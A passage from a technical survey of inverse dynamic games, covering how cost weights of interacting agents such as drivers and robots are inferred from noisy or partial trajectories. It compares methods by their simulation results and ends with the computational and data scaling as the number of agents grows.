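Those tests used trajectories from the kind of game the method assumes. With people or animals, nobody knows in advance which features matter or whether the players are in equilibrium. Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024) show in *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods* that the weights with the smallest residual also give the trajectories closest to the recording only if the recording is an equilibrium for the assumed features. A poor fit after minimising the residual therefore does not prove that the game model is wrong, since other weights on the same features might fit well.

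The mismatch arises because the residual measures the slope of the cost at the recorded input, not the distance to the best input. If a quadratic cost has a slope of 0.1 at the recorded input and a curvature of 10, the best input is 0.01 away. If the curvature is 0.01, the residual is the same but the best input is 10 away.

Karg and colleagues recommend validating a game model with the slower direct approach, which solves the game for each candidate set of weights and compares the resulting trajectories with the recorded ones. Once suitable features are known, the residual method can estimate the weights quickly and tolerates some measurement noise.

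They applied this to two mobile robots steered by people, who had to avoid a collision. According to the summary of the larger DFG project, *Inverse Dynamische Spiele in der Regelungstechnik*, the game model is promising for collision avoidance between humans but did not describe robots running arbitrary automation algorithms well. This is unsurprising, because such algorithms need not minimise any cost.

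### A maximum entropy version for three kinds of play

Inga, Bischoff and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make players noisy instead of exactly optimal. As in the model of Ziebart and colleagues, a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its cost. The normalising integral now runs over continuous trajectories and is intractable, so they replace the cost with a quadratic approximation around the recording. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of player i's inputs is then

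$$-\tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log\det H,$$

where g contains the first derivatives of the player's cost with respect to its inputs and H the second derivatives. The first term is again a penalty for violating the first-order conditions, but dividing by the curvature H converts slopes into distances.

The method has a version for each of three solution concepts:

- In a cooperative game, the players minimise the sum of their costs. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. The observer fits one distribution to the sum.
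- In an open-loop Nash equilibrium, the observer fits a separate distribution for each player.
- In a feedback Nash equilibrium, the observer first estimates everyone's feedback rules and substitutes the other players' rules into the equation of motion and the features. Each player then faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

Inga and colleagues prove that the estimates are "unbiased" in the unusual sense that trajectories drawn from the fitted model have the same expected cost, under the true weights, as trajectories drawn from the true model. They do not prove that the estimated weights are right on average. The result requires the recordings to have the same average features as the true model, and in the Nash versions the recordings must match each player's separate distribution.

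Inga and colleagues also say that the result is exact when the costs are quadratic and the recording is an exact solution of the game. A one-step example contradicts this. A player starts at 1, adds u and has cost $q(1+u)^2 + u^2$. If q = 1, the best choice is u = −0.5. When this choice is observed and the weight on $u^2$ is fixed at 1, the likelihood is highest at q = √5, or about 2.24. This happens because choices are noisy under the model and a steeper cost means less noise, so a noise-free choice raises the estimate of q. Choices drawn from the fitted model have an expected true cost of 0.88, compared with 1 for choices drawn from the true model. The relative error shrinks if the assumed noise is small. With both true weights at 100, the estimate of q is about 101.

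In their simulations, two players tilt a beam to control a ball rolling along it. The table shows player 1's weights, estimated from noise-free recordings of each kind of play. The weight on player 1's own torque, which is 2, is the reference.

| | Ball position | Ball velocity | Beam angle | Beam angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open-loop, nonlinear motion | 19.70 | 0.92 | 2.35 | 0.64 |
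| Open-loop, linearised motion | 19.36 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| Feedback, linearised motion | 19.42 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Cooperative, nonlinear motion | 10.12 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 1.32 |

The trajectories computed from these estimates were off by at most about 3 percent of a signal's peak. The main weight is accurate in both Nash cases, but the beam-angle weight is not, and in the feedback case it has the wrong sign. The beam-angle weight evidently has little influence on this motion, so a close fit is weak evidence that its estimate is correct.

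The cooperative row is half of a shared total. Only the summed cost affects cooperative play, so the players' individual weights cannot be recovered from the recording, and the method gives both players almost the same weights. Inga and colleagues write that the estimated sum resembles the true one, which holds for ball position (20.2, compared with a true total of 21) but not for beam angle (1.2, compared with 11).

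### All the costs that fit

Linear-quadratic games allow an observer to compute the whole set of costs that explain the behaviour. In these games the motion is linear and each player's cost is quadratic in the state and the inputs:

$$\dot x = Ax + \sum_j B_j u_j, \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty \Big(x^\top Q_i x + \sum_j u_j^\top R_{ij} u_j\Big)\, dt.$$

Feedback equilibria with linear rules $u_i = -K_i x$ satisfy coupled Riccati equations. If $P_i$ is the matrix for which player i's total cost from state x is $x^\top P_i x$, and $F = A - \sum_j B_j K_j$ describes the motion under everyone's rules, these equations are

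$$P_i F + F^\top P_i + Q_i + \sum_j K_j^\top R_{ij} K_j = 0, \qquad R_{ii} K_i = B_i^\top P_i.$$

The equations are nonlinear when the rules are unknown, but the observer already knows the rules. Inga, Bischoff and colleagues use this in *Solution Sets for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*. With $K_j$ and $F$ known, the equations are linear in $Q_i$, $R_{ij}$ and $P_i$. Eliminating $P_i$ leaves a linear system $M_i\theta_i = 0$, where $\theta_i$ now lists the entries of player i's cost matrices. Every solution explains the behaviour if its $R_{ii}$ is positive definite, meaning that any nonzero input by player i adds to that player's own cost.

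In the earlier two-player example, let player 1 also pay $r_{12}u_2^2$ for player 2's effort. Since $u_2 = -x$, this costs player 1 the same as an extra $r_{12}x^2$, and the linear system reduces to one equation:

$$q_1 + r_{12} = 4.$$

Player 1 may care only about the state ($q_1 = 4$), or a little about the state and a lot about sparing player 2 effort ($q_1 = 1$, $r_{12} = 3$). If player 2 left, player 1 would use $u_1 = -3.24x$ under the first explanation and $u_1 = -2.41x$ under the second. In an open-loop game, $r_{12}$ would have no effect, because player 1 would treat player 2's effort as fixed.

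The system $M_i\theta_i = 0$ has one equation for each combination of a state variable and one of the player's inputs. The paper's three-player example has four state variables and two inputs per player, so each player has eight equations. Each player would have 19 unknown entries with general symmetric cost matrices but has ten with diagonal ones, which leaves two free dimensions, one of which is the overall scale.

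In a two-player example with position and velocity as the state, the costs were unique up to scale. This uniqueness depended on assuming that the cost matrices were diagonal and that neither player cared about the other's effort. With general symmetric matrices, the problem would have five unknowns but still only two equations.

*Offline and Online Nonlinear Inverse Differential Games* (Karg, Varga and Hohmann, 2024) extends solution sets to nonlinear feedback games. Its offline method computes all equivalent weights, and its online method converges to one of them. When the form of the costs is unknown, the observer must choose features compatible with the assumed form of the value function (the lowest cost achievable from each state). For instance, if a single player controls $\dot x = u$ with an effort cost of $u^2$, and the value function contains $x^2$ and $x^4$, the cost must also contain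 $x^6$, or no weights will satisfy the equations.

### Algorithms that return one equivalent game

Sometimes a designer needs only one game that reproduces the observed rules. Martirosyan and Cao (2023), in *Inverse linear-quadratic nonzero-sum differential games*, call such a game equivalent to the observed one. Their algorithm estimates the feedback rules by least squares and fixes all the $R_{ij}$ at chosen values. It then adjusts each player's value matrix by gradient descent until it implies the estimated rule, and computes $Q_i$ from the Riccati equation. The resulting $Q_i$ depends on the chosen $R_{ij}$. In the two-player example, $q_1$ is 4 when $r_{12}$ is fixed at 0 and 1 when $r_{12}$ is fixed at 3. Other equivalent games can be derived without running the algorithm again.

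If the observer knows $A$ and the $B_i$, solving $M_i\theta_i = 0$ is more direct than the iterative approach and gives the full set of solutions. The iterative approach is more useful in its model-free form, which replaces $A$ and the $B_i$ with data from the running system. Martirosyan and Cao (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Non-Cooperative Linear-Quadratic Output-feedback Differential Games*, develop a version for when each player sees only part of the state. They add a correction at every step so that each player's rule uses only what that player can see. The model-free form requires someone to apply inputs to the system, so a recording alone is not enough.

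The discrete-time algorithm in Martirosyan and Cao (2023), *Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Linear-quadratic Dynamic Non-cooperative Games*, can fail to converge if $Q_i$ starts too high, because its update can raise $Q_i$ but never lower it. For example, if a player faces $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ given the others' rules, and chooses $u_t = -0.5x_t$, the correct state weight is 0.5 for an effort weight of 1. The algorithm's estimate rises towards 0.5 if it starts at 0, but grows without limit if it starts at 1. The paper's convergence theorem allows any nonnegative starting value, so it is too general as stated.

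### Noise that depends on what the players do

If random disturbances have the same strength whatever the players do, the equilibrium conditions are the same as without noise, so the inverse problem need not be harder. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) uses this fact to infer costs in games with a fixed end time, where the feedback rules change as the end approaches.

The conditions do change if the noise grows with the players' inputs, as it may when people control a machine. Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, treat this case with the model

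$$dx = \Big(Ax + \sum_j B_j u_j\Big)dt + \Big(Cx + \sum_j D_j u_j\Big)d\omega,$$

where ω is a random walk in continuous time. They prove that a modified set of Riccati equations is necessary and sufficient for a linear feedback equilibrium. These equations also become linear in the cost weights once the rules are known.

Adding noise of $0.5\,u_1\,d\omega$ to the two-player example changes the weights implied by the rules $u_1 = -2x$ and $u_2 = -x$ from $q_1 = 4$ and $q_2 = 3$ to $q_1 = 8$ and $q_2 = 2$. Acting is now risky for player 1, who must care more about the state to keep acting so strongly. The noise also grows as the state moves away from zero, which gives player 2 another reason to push it back, so a smaller weight explains the same effort. An observer who ignored the noise would infer only half of player 1's true weight on the state.

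Each player's equations depend on the others' rules but not on their costs, so the solution set consists of every combination of one admissible cost per player. The earlier solution-set paper writes it as a union of the players' sets, which does not describe these combinations. Günther and colleagues caution that a game in the set may have equilibria other than the observed one.

They tested the result on a game with one state variable and two players, using 20 simulated trajectories. The feedback rules came out exactly, because the noise disturbed the state and not the measurements. With player 1's own effort weight set to 1, their numbers imply the single condition

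$$q_1 + 1.46\, r_{12} = 2.73.$$

The true values, 2 and 0.5, are one point on this line. Günther and colleagues drew 1,000 admissible cost functions for each player, none of them the true one, and checked all one million combinations. Every combination satisfied the equilibrium equations to within rounding error.

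## Inferring costs from noisy, partial and ongoing observations

The residual method needs every player's states and inputs for the whole game, but a self-driving car has much less data. Its sensors measure the positions of nearby cars with some error, but not their acceleration or steering, and often not their speed. Other vehicles block its view for seconds at a time, and it has to predict what the cars around it will do before the encounter ends.

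Computing the missing quantities from positions amplifies small measurement errors. Suppose a sensor measures a car's position every 0.1 seconds with a standard error of 10 centimetres. A speed computed from two successive positions then has a standard error of 1.4 metres per second. For an acceleration computed from three positions, the standard error is about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the maximum braking deceleration of an ordinary car.

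Noise also biases the inferred costs. In the earlier example, the player starts at 1, adds u and pays $q(1+u)^2 + u^2$. If q = 1, the player moves to 0.5. Suppose an observer measures only the end position of each move, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, then computes u from each measurement and estimates q by minimising the squared violations of the optimality condition. As the number of observed moves grows, the estimate approaches 0.6 rather than 1. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the estimate approaches zero, which would mean that the player does not care where it ends up.

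### Estimating the motion and the costs together

Peters and colleagues avoid this bias by treating the true motion as unknown too. Let $y_t$ be the measurement at time t, and let h give the measurement that a state would produce without noise, for instance by leaving out the speeds. If all measurements are equally reliable, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta,\, x,\, u,\, \psi} \; \sum_t \lVert y_t - h(x_t) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x, u, \psi; \theta) = 0.$$

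The unknowns are the cost weights θ, the complete trajectories of states x and inputs u, and the costates ψ. G contains the equations of motion and every player's first-order conditions for an open-loop Nash equilibrium. This method searches for a motion that satisfies these conditions exactly and is as close as possible to the recording, whereas the residual method treats the recording as the actual motion and searches for costs under which it nearly satisfies the equilibrium conditions.

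In the one-move example, a player with weight q ends at 1/(1 + q), so estimating q only requires finding the end position that best fits the measurements. As the number of measurements grows, this position approaches 0.5 and the estimate of q approaches 1 at either noise level.

The equilibrium conditions also help the observer estimate what the sensors don't measure. For example, a car's speed has to be consistent with its positions before and after, and with a plan that is optimal for some set of cost weights. But the observer can no longer solve a separate problem for each player, because every player's conditions include the unknown motion of all the players.

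A plan that is only locally optimal can still satisfy the first-order conditions, and the observer again has to restrict the weights to exclude constant costs.

### Why the search is harder

The residual method's equations are linear in the unknowns, so it has a convex problem to solve. That advantage disappears here, even when the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. For a player whose state cost has the known matrix Q and the unknown weight θ, one of the conditions is

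$$\theta\, Q x_t + \psi_{t-1} - A^\top \psi_t = 0.$$

If the recording is noisy, $x_t$ is no longer a known vector, so the equations multiply two unknowns, θ and $x_t$. The solution set of such equations is generally not convex. For example, (2, 3) and (3, 2) both solve $ab = 6$, but their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25.

The search can therefore stop at a local optimum even though a better estimate exists, and the result may depend on the starting point. Peters and colleagues start from a trajectory fitted to the measurements and the equations of motion, without using the players' costs.

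### Encounters that are not over

For an encounter still in progress, the method sums measurement errors over only the observed steps but imposes the equilibrium conditions on future steps too. Its state estimates up to the present are a cleaned-up version of the recording, and its later estimates are predictions.

Including future steps also improves the cost estimates, because people act in anticipation of later events. In one simulated encounter, two cars cross paths, and one turns left well before the other comes near. After 10 of the 25 time steps, the joint method explained the turn by a modest proximity penalty that becomes important later in the encounter. The residual method had to assume that the game ended at the last observation, so it could explain the early turn only by a very large proximity penalty. It therefore predicted that the cars would speed away from each other.

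To predict continuously, an observer can move a fixed-length window of past measurements and future steps forward in time, which keeps the problem from growing. The method still has to be given the form of each car's cost function, and in the two-car tests it was also given where each car was going.

### Tests with two and five cars

In the main test, two simulated cars each had five unknown cost weights: on missing the goal, coming close to the other car, speed, turning and acceleration. Peters and colleagues generated 40 noisy recordings at each of 22 noise levels, each covering a complete 25-second encounter. They compared their method with the residual method, to which they had to add a first step that estimates the states and inputs from the measurements.

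Both methods recovered the weights from noise-free data, even without measured speeds. As the noise grew, the residual method's estimates quickly got worse. When the sensors measured the full state, 104 of its 880 estimates gave games the solver could not solve, which made them useless for prediction. Without measured speeds, the number rose to 218. The joint method had no such failures.

In a test that varied the number of observed steps from 5 to 15, Peters and colleagues' method also predicted the next ten steps better from 5 observations than the residual method did from 15. The residual method ran faster because its problem is convex. Peters and colleagues describe their runtime as moderate on a laptop processor, with code they had not optimised for speed.

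With five cars on a highway, the joint method again gave more accurate weights and trajectories than the residual method. Hiding the speeds hardly changed the residual method's errors in the weights but made its reconstructed trajectories noticeably worse. The residual method does not account for some weights affecting the motion much more than others, whereas a method that fits trajectories does. Finally, the joint method used the last 5 seconds of measurements to predict the motion of all five cars over the next 10 seconds.

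The simulated drivers played the kind of game that the method assumes, so these tests do not show how well it works for drivers who follow some other rule.

### Updating a belief while driving

A driver's preferences change slowly compared with the rate at which measurements arrive, so a robot can also revise its previous estimate a little at each step. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) does this with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through a nonlinear model. The robot keeps a Gaussian belief about each other driver's preferred speed, preferred lane and weight on keeping a distance, which represents the driver's aggressiveness.

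At each step the filter picks a few guesses spread around its current estimate, solves a game for each one, and compares the predicted next states with the one that occurs. Suppose the robot estimates that a driver wants to go at 25 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 5. For preferred speeds of 20, 25 and 30, the solver predicts that the driver's speed in one second will be 22, 23 and 24. The robot then measures 23.5, with a standard error of 1. Its estimate rises to 26.25, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The estimate moves only partway to 27.5, the preferred speed that would match the measurement, because noise could also account for the difference.

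The filter needs no derivatives of the game's solution, but it has to solve many games. With two other drivers, there are six unknowns, and each update requires solving a game for each of thirteen guesses at their values. On a 16-core processor, planning and estimation together ran at 132 updates per second with two players, 38 with three and 11 with four, as both the number of games and the computation needed for each one grew.

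In 50 simulations of 12 seconds each, the typical error in the preferred speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error in the preferred lane by a factor of 20, but the error in aggressiveness only halved. Predictions of the next 3 seconds were about 4 metres off at first, but within about a second they were nearly as good as those of a predictor that knew the true costs. Predictions that assumed every car would keep its speed and direction were almost as good when cars were overtaking, but much worse when they were merging.

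Aggressiveness is hard to estimate while the cars are far apart because it has no effect then. But a robot deciding whether to pull into a gap needs to know, before the two cars are close, how the driver behind will react. Until then, it can only plan for the uncertainty. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that the difficulty matters little, since the aggressiveness weight does not affect the predictions at that distance either. That is true of the other car's motion at that moment, but not of how it will react if the robot pulls in.

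### Drivers who respond to what they see

Both methods assume open-loop play. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) infers costs for players who follow feedback rules. Because the first-order conditions of a feedback equilibrium are hard to evaluate, the method solves the game for the current cost estimate and improves the estimate by gradient descent.

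The game solver repeatedly approximates the game near the current trajectory with a linear-quadratic game. To find the gradient, Li and colleagues differentiate the solution of the last approximation and ignore how the approximation itself would change with the costs. In their experiments, the error still fell steadily on average. The method alternates between updating its estimates of the unknown starting state and the costs.

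The main test simulates a car that tries to guide a second car into a particular lane. The observer does not see speeds and loses sight of both cars for 9 of the 40 time steps. The feedback method recovered the true trajectories better than the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues, and the costs it inferred gave better predictions from new starting positions. The simulated drivers were playing a feedback game, so the result shows how much worse an observer does by wrongly assuming an open-loop game, but not which assumption suits real drivers. A second test added a third car.

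Li and colleagues also prove that two quite different sets of costs can produce the same motion from every starting point. Two players push a shared state towards zero over two moves:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_1 + u_2.$$

Player 1's cost at each step is $Q_1x^2 + u_1^2$ and player 2's is $Q_2x^2 + 2u_2^2$, with no effort term at the final step. The weights $Q_1 = 1$ and $Q_2 = 1$ produce the same states as $Q_1 = 0.5$ and $Q_2 = 2$. In both cases, the first move leaves 34 percent of the initial distance from zero, and the second leaves 40 percent of the remaining distance.

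The ambiguity arises because the second pair of weights swaps the players' roles. In the first pair, player 1 cares twice as much about the state relative to effort as player 2 does, and in the second, player 2 cares twice as much as player 1. An observer who sees only the shared state cannot tell which player is exerting more effort, but one who also sees the inputs can. Li and colleagues suggest penalising large weights to reduce the ambiguity. Here the penalty favours the first pair, which is correct in their example, but it would favour that pair even if the second were correct. Cars are easier in this respect because each has its own position, so an observer knows which driver moved it.

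### Noise in the driver

The methods above treat any departure from equilibrium as measurement noise. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) instead models the players' choices as noisy. Its entropic cost equilibrium is the quantal response equilibrium for continuous states and actions, with an inverse temperature of 1.

If the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the costs are quadratic, the equilibrium policies can be computed exactly from Riccati equations. For other games, Mehr and colleagues repeatedly approximate the game as one of this kind, much as Li and colleagues do. To infer the costs, their algorithm computes the equilibrium for the current weights and adjusts the weights until the equilibrium's average features match those of the demonstrations. The demonstrations must include both states and inputs.

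The inferred costs depend on which source of noise the observer assumes. If a car appears to wander within its lane, the driver may be steering carelessly or the sensor may be imprecise. The wandering suggests that the driver puts little weight on staying in the middle if the observer attributes it to the driver, but not if the observer attributes it to the sensor. Random disturbances to the motion, such as gusts of wind, are a third possible source, and *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* estimates their strength together with the costs.

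### Why a single estimate is dangerous

Suppose a robot reaches a junction as another car approaches. From its observations so far, the robot estimates a 70 percent chance that the other car will go straight and a 30 percent chance that it will turn left across the robot's path. Yielding costs the robot 5 in lost time. Going first costs nothing if the other car goes straight and 100 if it turns. A robot that plans only for the most probable intention goes first, at an expected cost of 30. A robot that weighs both possibilities yields, and would do so whenever the chance of a left turn exceeded 5 percent.

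LUCIDGames can account for some of this uncertainty. It fits ellipses around the trajectories predicted from its different guesses, and the robot has to stay out of them. In a simulation where a robot and another car both had to pass an obstacle, the robot slowed down until it could tell who would go first. Without the ellipses, it did not slow down. But the method's belief is Gaussian, so it has only one peak. If the other car will either go straight or turn left, the belief may centre on a destination between the two roads, even though no driver wants to go there.

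Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, allow several peaks. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress data into a few hidden numbers z and reconstruct the data from them. The first network, the encoder, turns an observation y into a Gaussian distribution over z. The second, the decoder, turns z into the unknown parameters of the game, such as the other car's destination. A game solver then computes the equilibrium trajectory for those parameters, and training makes it resemble the observed one by maximising

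$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid y)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid y)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a standard Gaussian p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The solver accepts only game parameters, so the decoder has to produce them, and the training data doesn't need labels for the drivers' true destinations. Because the decoder is nonlinear, a distribution with a single peak in z can become one with several peaks over destinations.

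Feeding standard Gaussian noise into the decoder gives a prior, which describes what drivers in the training data tend to want. Feeding in the encoder's output instead gives the updated distribution for one driver. Sampling needs no game solver, so drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds, although training takes about 14 hours. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) also uses Bayesian methods to infer agents' objectives during an interaction.

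A distribution is most useful when different preferences would produce the same motion. On a simulated highway, a driver stuck behind a slow car moves the same way whether they want to go slightly faster or much faster. In the training data, the rear drivers' preferred speeds clustered around 6 and 14 metres per second. The method inferred a broad distribution with two peaks when the car in front held the rear driver up, and a single speed when the road ahead was free.

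### How much the distribution helps

Jain and colleagues tested the effect on safety by simulating 1,500 encounters per method between a robot and one other car, which was equally likely to turn left or go straight. They counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did in trials where the robot knew the other car's destination. The table gives collision rates in percent for the trials where the other car turned left.

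| How the robot planned | Other car arrived first | Robot arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost over the inferred distribution | 0.0 | 0.86 |
| Most probable destination in that distribution | 0.78 | 2.24 |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05 | 7.59 |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the prior | 16.28 | 6.03 |
| Random draw from the prior, no inference | 17.83 | 7.59 |

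Maximum likelihood estimation does little better than random draws from the prior, because many destinations explain the other car's motion equally well before it starts to turn. The search therefore returns an estimate close to its starting guess. By the time the motion is informative, the robot has often already committed to a course of action.

Most of the improvement comes from the trained inference, since the robot in the second row also plans for a single destination. Using the whole distribution reduces the collision rate further, but the evidence for this is weaker. The percentages in the first column are consistent with 129 trials, in which case the top two rows would differ by a single collision. The more cautious robot, which used the whole distribution, also drove less efficiently than the one that planned for the most probable destination when the other car went straight.

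A camera can help before the other car has done anything informative. Jain and colleagues added a second decoder, which reconstructs image features from the same hidden numbers, and tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic graphics. In one test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals. When the left-turning car arrived first, the collision rate was 0.0 percent with images and 1.57 percent without. In another test, trucks could not turn left, and the collision rate for left-turning cars was 0.58 percent with images and 1.73 percent without.

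These differences also seem to amount to about two collisions each. The effect on comfort was clearer, because a robot that recognised a truck did not swerve to avoid a turn the truck would not make. All of these results rely on the learned prior, and the test drivers had the same habits as the drivers in the training data. The robot would have been unprepared for a truck that did turn left.

### Inference and planning with more agents

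In *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) address larger groups of agents. A neural network takes the agents' recent trajectories and, if available, a map, and outputs each agent's weights on distance to the goal, proximity to others, leaving the lane and effort. They train the network under the maximum entropy model, using 30 simulated alternatives to each demonstration to approximate the sum over all trajectories.

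The planner then computes a feedback equilibrium in which each agent's objective also includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. This penalty is up to ten times as strong near obstacles and other agents as in open space, so agents stay closer to the reference policy where mistakes are dangerous.

The demonstrations came from simulation. The table compares the framework with the method of Peters and colleagues, with a planner that assumes the other agents keep a constant velocity, and with KLGame, an earlier method whose penalty has a fixed strength. The error is the average distance between the planned and true positions over 50 trials. In the five-agent task, cars merge onto a highway, and in the other tasks, agents swap places.

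| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collisions** | | | | |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Peters and colleagues | 0 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Constant velocity | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| KLGame | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| **Trajectory error** | | | | |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.13 | 3.21 | 11.03 | 18.63 |
| Peters and colleagues | 0.12 | 7.25 | 16.09 | 32.44 |
| Constant velocity | 0.12 | 5.22 | 15.26 | 28.92 |
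| KLGame | 0.15 | 3.27 | 13.20 | 21.35 |

With two agents, the methods perform almost equally well. With more agents, the new framework has the smallest errors, although they are still large. Its planner starts its search from the expert's trajectory, which may explain some of its advantage. Keeping the penalty's strength constant raised the number of collisions from 4 to 6 with twenty agents and from 0 to 1 in the merging task.

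The results for the inferred weights are hard to use. Liu and colleagues define the error as one minus the average cosine similarity between the true and estimated weights, which cannot exceed 1 when all weights are positive, yet they report 3.82 for their own method with twenty agents. They also add a training penalty meant to enforce traffic rules. As written, the penalty depends only on the demonstrations, so it could not affect what the network learns. But removing it raised the number of collisions in the merging task from 0 to 2, so the implementation evidently differs from the formula.

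### Simulated drivers and real ones

Only two of these six studies involved people.

| | What it infers | Assumed play | Agents | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | One set of costs | Open-loop | 2 and 5 | Simulation |
| Le Cleac'h and colleagues | Belief with one peak | Open-loop, replanned | 2 to 4 | Simulation |
| Li and colleagues | One set of costs | Feedback | 2 and 3 | Simulation |
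| Mehr and colleagues | One set of costs | Noisy feedback | 2 and 3 in simulation | Simulation and recorded human driving |
| Jain and colleagues | Belief with several peaks | Open-loop, replanned | 2 | Simulation |
| Liu and colleagues | One set of costs per scene | Noisy feedback | 2, 4, 5 and 20 in simulation; 3 on the floor | Simulation; two robots and a person |

Mehr and colleagues used the INTERACTION dataset, which contains recorded traffic from several countries. The drivers' true costs are unknown, so they could check only the model's predictions. The model predicted the drivers' behaviour better than methods that treat each driver in isolation. Its accuracy was close to that of the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-designed formula for how a car follows the one ahead, which involves no equilibrium. The result supports modelling interaction, but it is weak evidence that drivers play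 the game the model assumes.

Liu and colleagues had two small wheeled robots and a person swap places and cross paths, using strategies learned from people's joystick demonstrations. Each planning step took an average of 35 of the 100 milliseconds available. The planner is therefore fast enough to run among people, but the experiment did not test whether the inferred costs were right.

Real drivers also lack information that simulated ones have. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that the other drivers know everyone's costs, because otherwise the robot would have to estimate the drivers' own estimates of those costs. In their experiments, however, they gave the simulated drivers slightly wrong values. A person who meets a self-driving car has to work out its costs, and may hang back while doing so. A robot that assumes the person already knows them would mistake this hesitation for a strong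 dislike of being close to other cars.

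## Why the problem grows so fast with the number of agents

Most of the experiments described so far involved two to five agents. Larger groups need more data and computation and are harder to train, and these difficulties grow at very different rates.

### Joint actions

Suppose every agent has five actions and its reward can depend on the whole joint action. Two agents have 25 joint actions, so there are 50 unknown rewards in each state. Ten agents have 9,765,625 joint actions, so there are nearly 98 million. Each agent's behaviour in a state provides only four numbers, its independent action probabilities, so two agents provide 8 numbers and ten provide 40.

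The number of joint states grows in the same way. If each agent can be in any of 25 grid cells, two agents have 625 joint positions and ten have about 95 trillion. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives this growth as the reason IRL is intractable for systems such as road networks with millions of vehicles. A neural network doesn't need a table of all the combinations, but it has to extrapolate to nearly all of them from the few in the data.

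Computation still grows this quickly when a method averages over the other agents' actions, if the average has to be exact. Haynam and colleagues note that MAMQL would have to compute one transition for every combination of the others' actions. That means 27 transitions for their four cars with three actions each, but almost two million for ten agents with five actions each.

### Data

In their preprint, Freihaut and Ramponi bound the number of samples needed to recover the feasible reward set from a Nash equilibrium with n players:

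$$S \, A_1 A_2 \cdots A_n \left(\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2}.$$

Here S is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of actions of player i, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and ε is the permitted Nash gap. The formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. If each agent has five actions, going from two agents to ten multiplies the bound by 390,625, while halving ε multiplies it by four.

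The product of the action counts appears because the algorithm samples every combination of state and joint action equally often, using a simulator that can start from any of them. The result is an upper bound on the number of samples needed with this uniform sampling, and other methods may need fewer. For example, an observer who knows that each car's motion depends only on its own driver can estimate ten small transition models instead of one model with almost ten million joint actions.

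There is some evidence that the number of samples must grow with the product of the players' action counts, at least for two players. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) studies the forward problem of finding an equilibrium. A method that samples transitions without knowing the reward needs a number of samples proportional to this product. For methods that know the reward, the lower bound grows only with the sum of the action counts. With five actions each, the product is 25 and the sum is 10. An observer doing IRL does not know the reward either, and Freihaut and Ramponi cite this result in support of their own bound. But the observer also has a recording of the experts' behaviour, which might make some of the sampling unnecessary.

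Copying the experts can be much easier than inferring their rewards. Freihaut and colleagues extend MURMAIL, their algorithm that queries the expert, to n players. Its bound grows only with n², so it is 25 times larger for ten agents than for two. The algorithm trains against one player at a time with the other policies fixed, so it does not have to cover every joint action. However, it returns only policies, not rewards.

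### Computing an equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be very hard. In a two-player game, it is easy once we know which actions each player uses, because the remaining conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities. But if each player has five actions, each could be using any of 31 sets of them, which gives 961 combinations for two players and about 820 trillion for ten. With three or more players, knowing these sets does not make the problem linear, because a player's expected reward contains products of the other players' probabilities.

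Better algorithms do not try every combination, but no known algorithm is fast for all games. Even with two players, finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. A typical problem in this class is like following a corridor to its other end, which certainly exists but may be exponentially many rooms away. Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps more when there are few players. For two players, an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial time finds an approximation with any fixed error, but with many players the problem remains PPAD-hard for some fixed error. These are worst-case results, and many games are easier.

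An observer who knows everyone's policies can skip this search, but a method that compares predicted play with recorded play must solve the game again each time it adjusts the rewards. The number of games to solve can also grow with the number of agents. LUCIDGames solves 13 games per update with two other drivers and 19 with three.

### Continuous games

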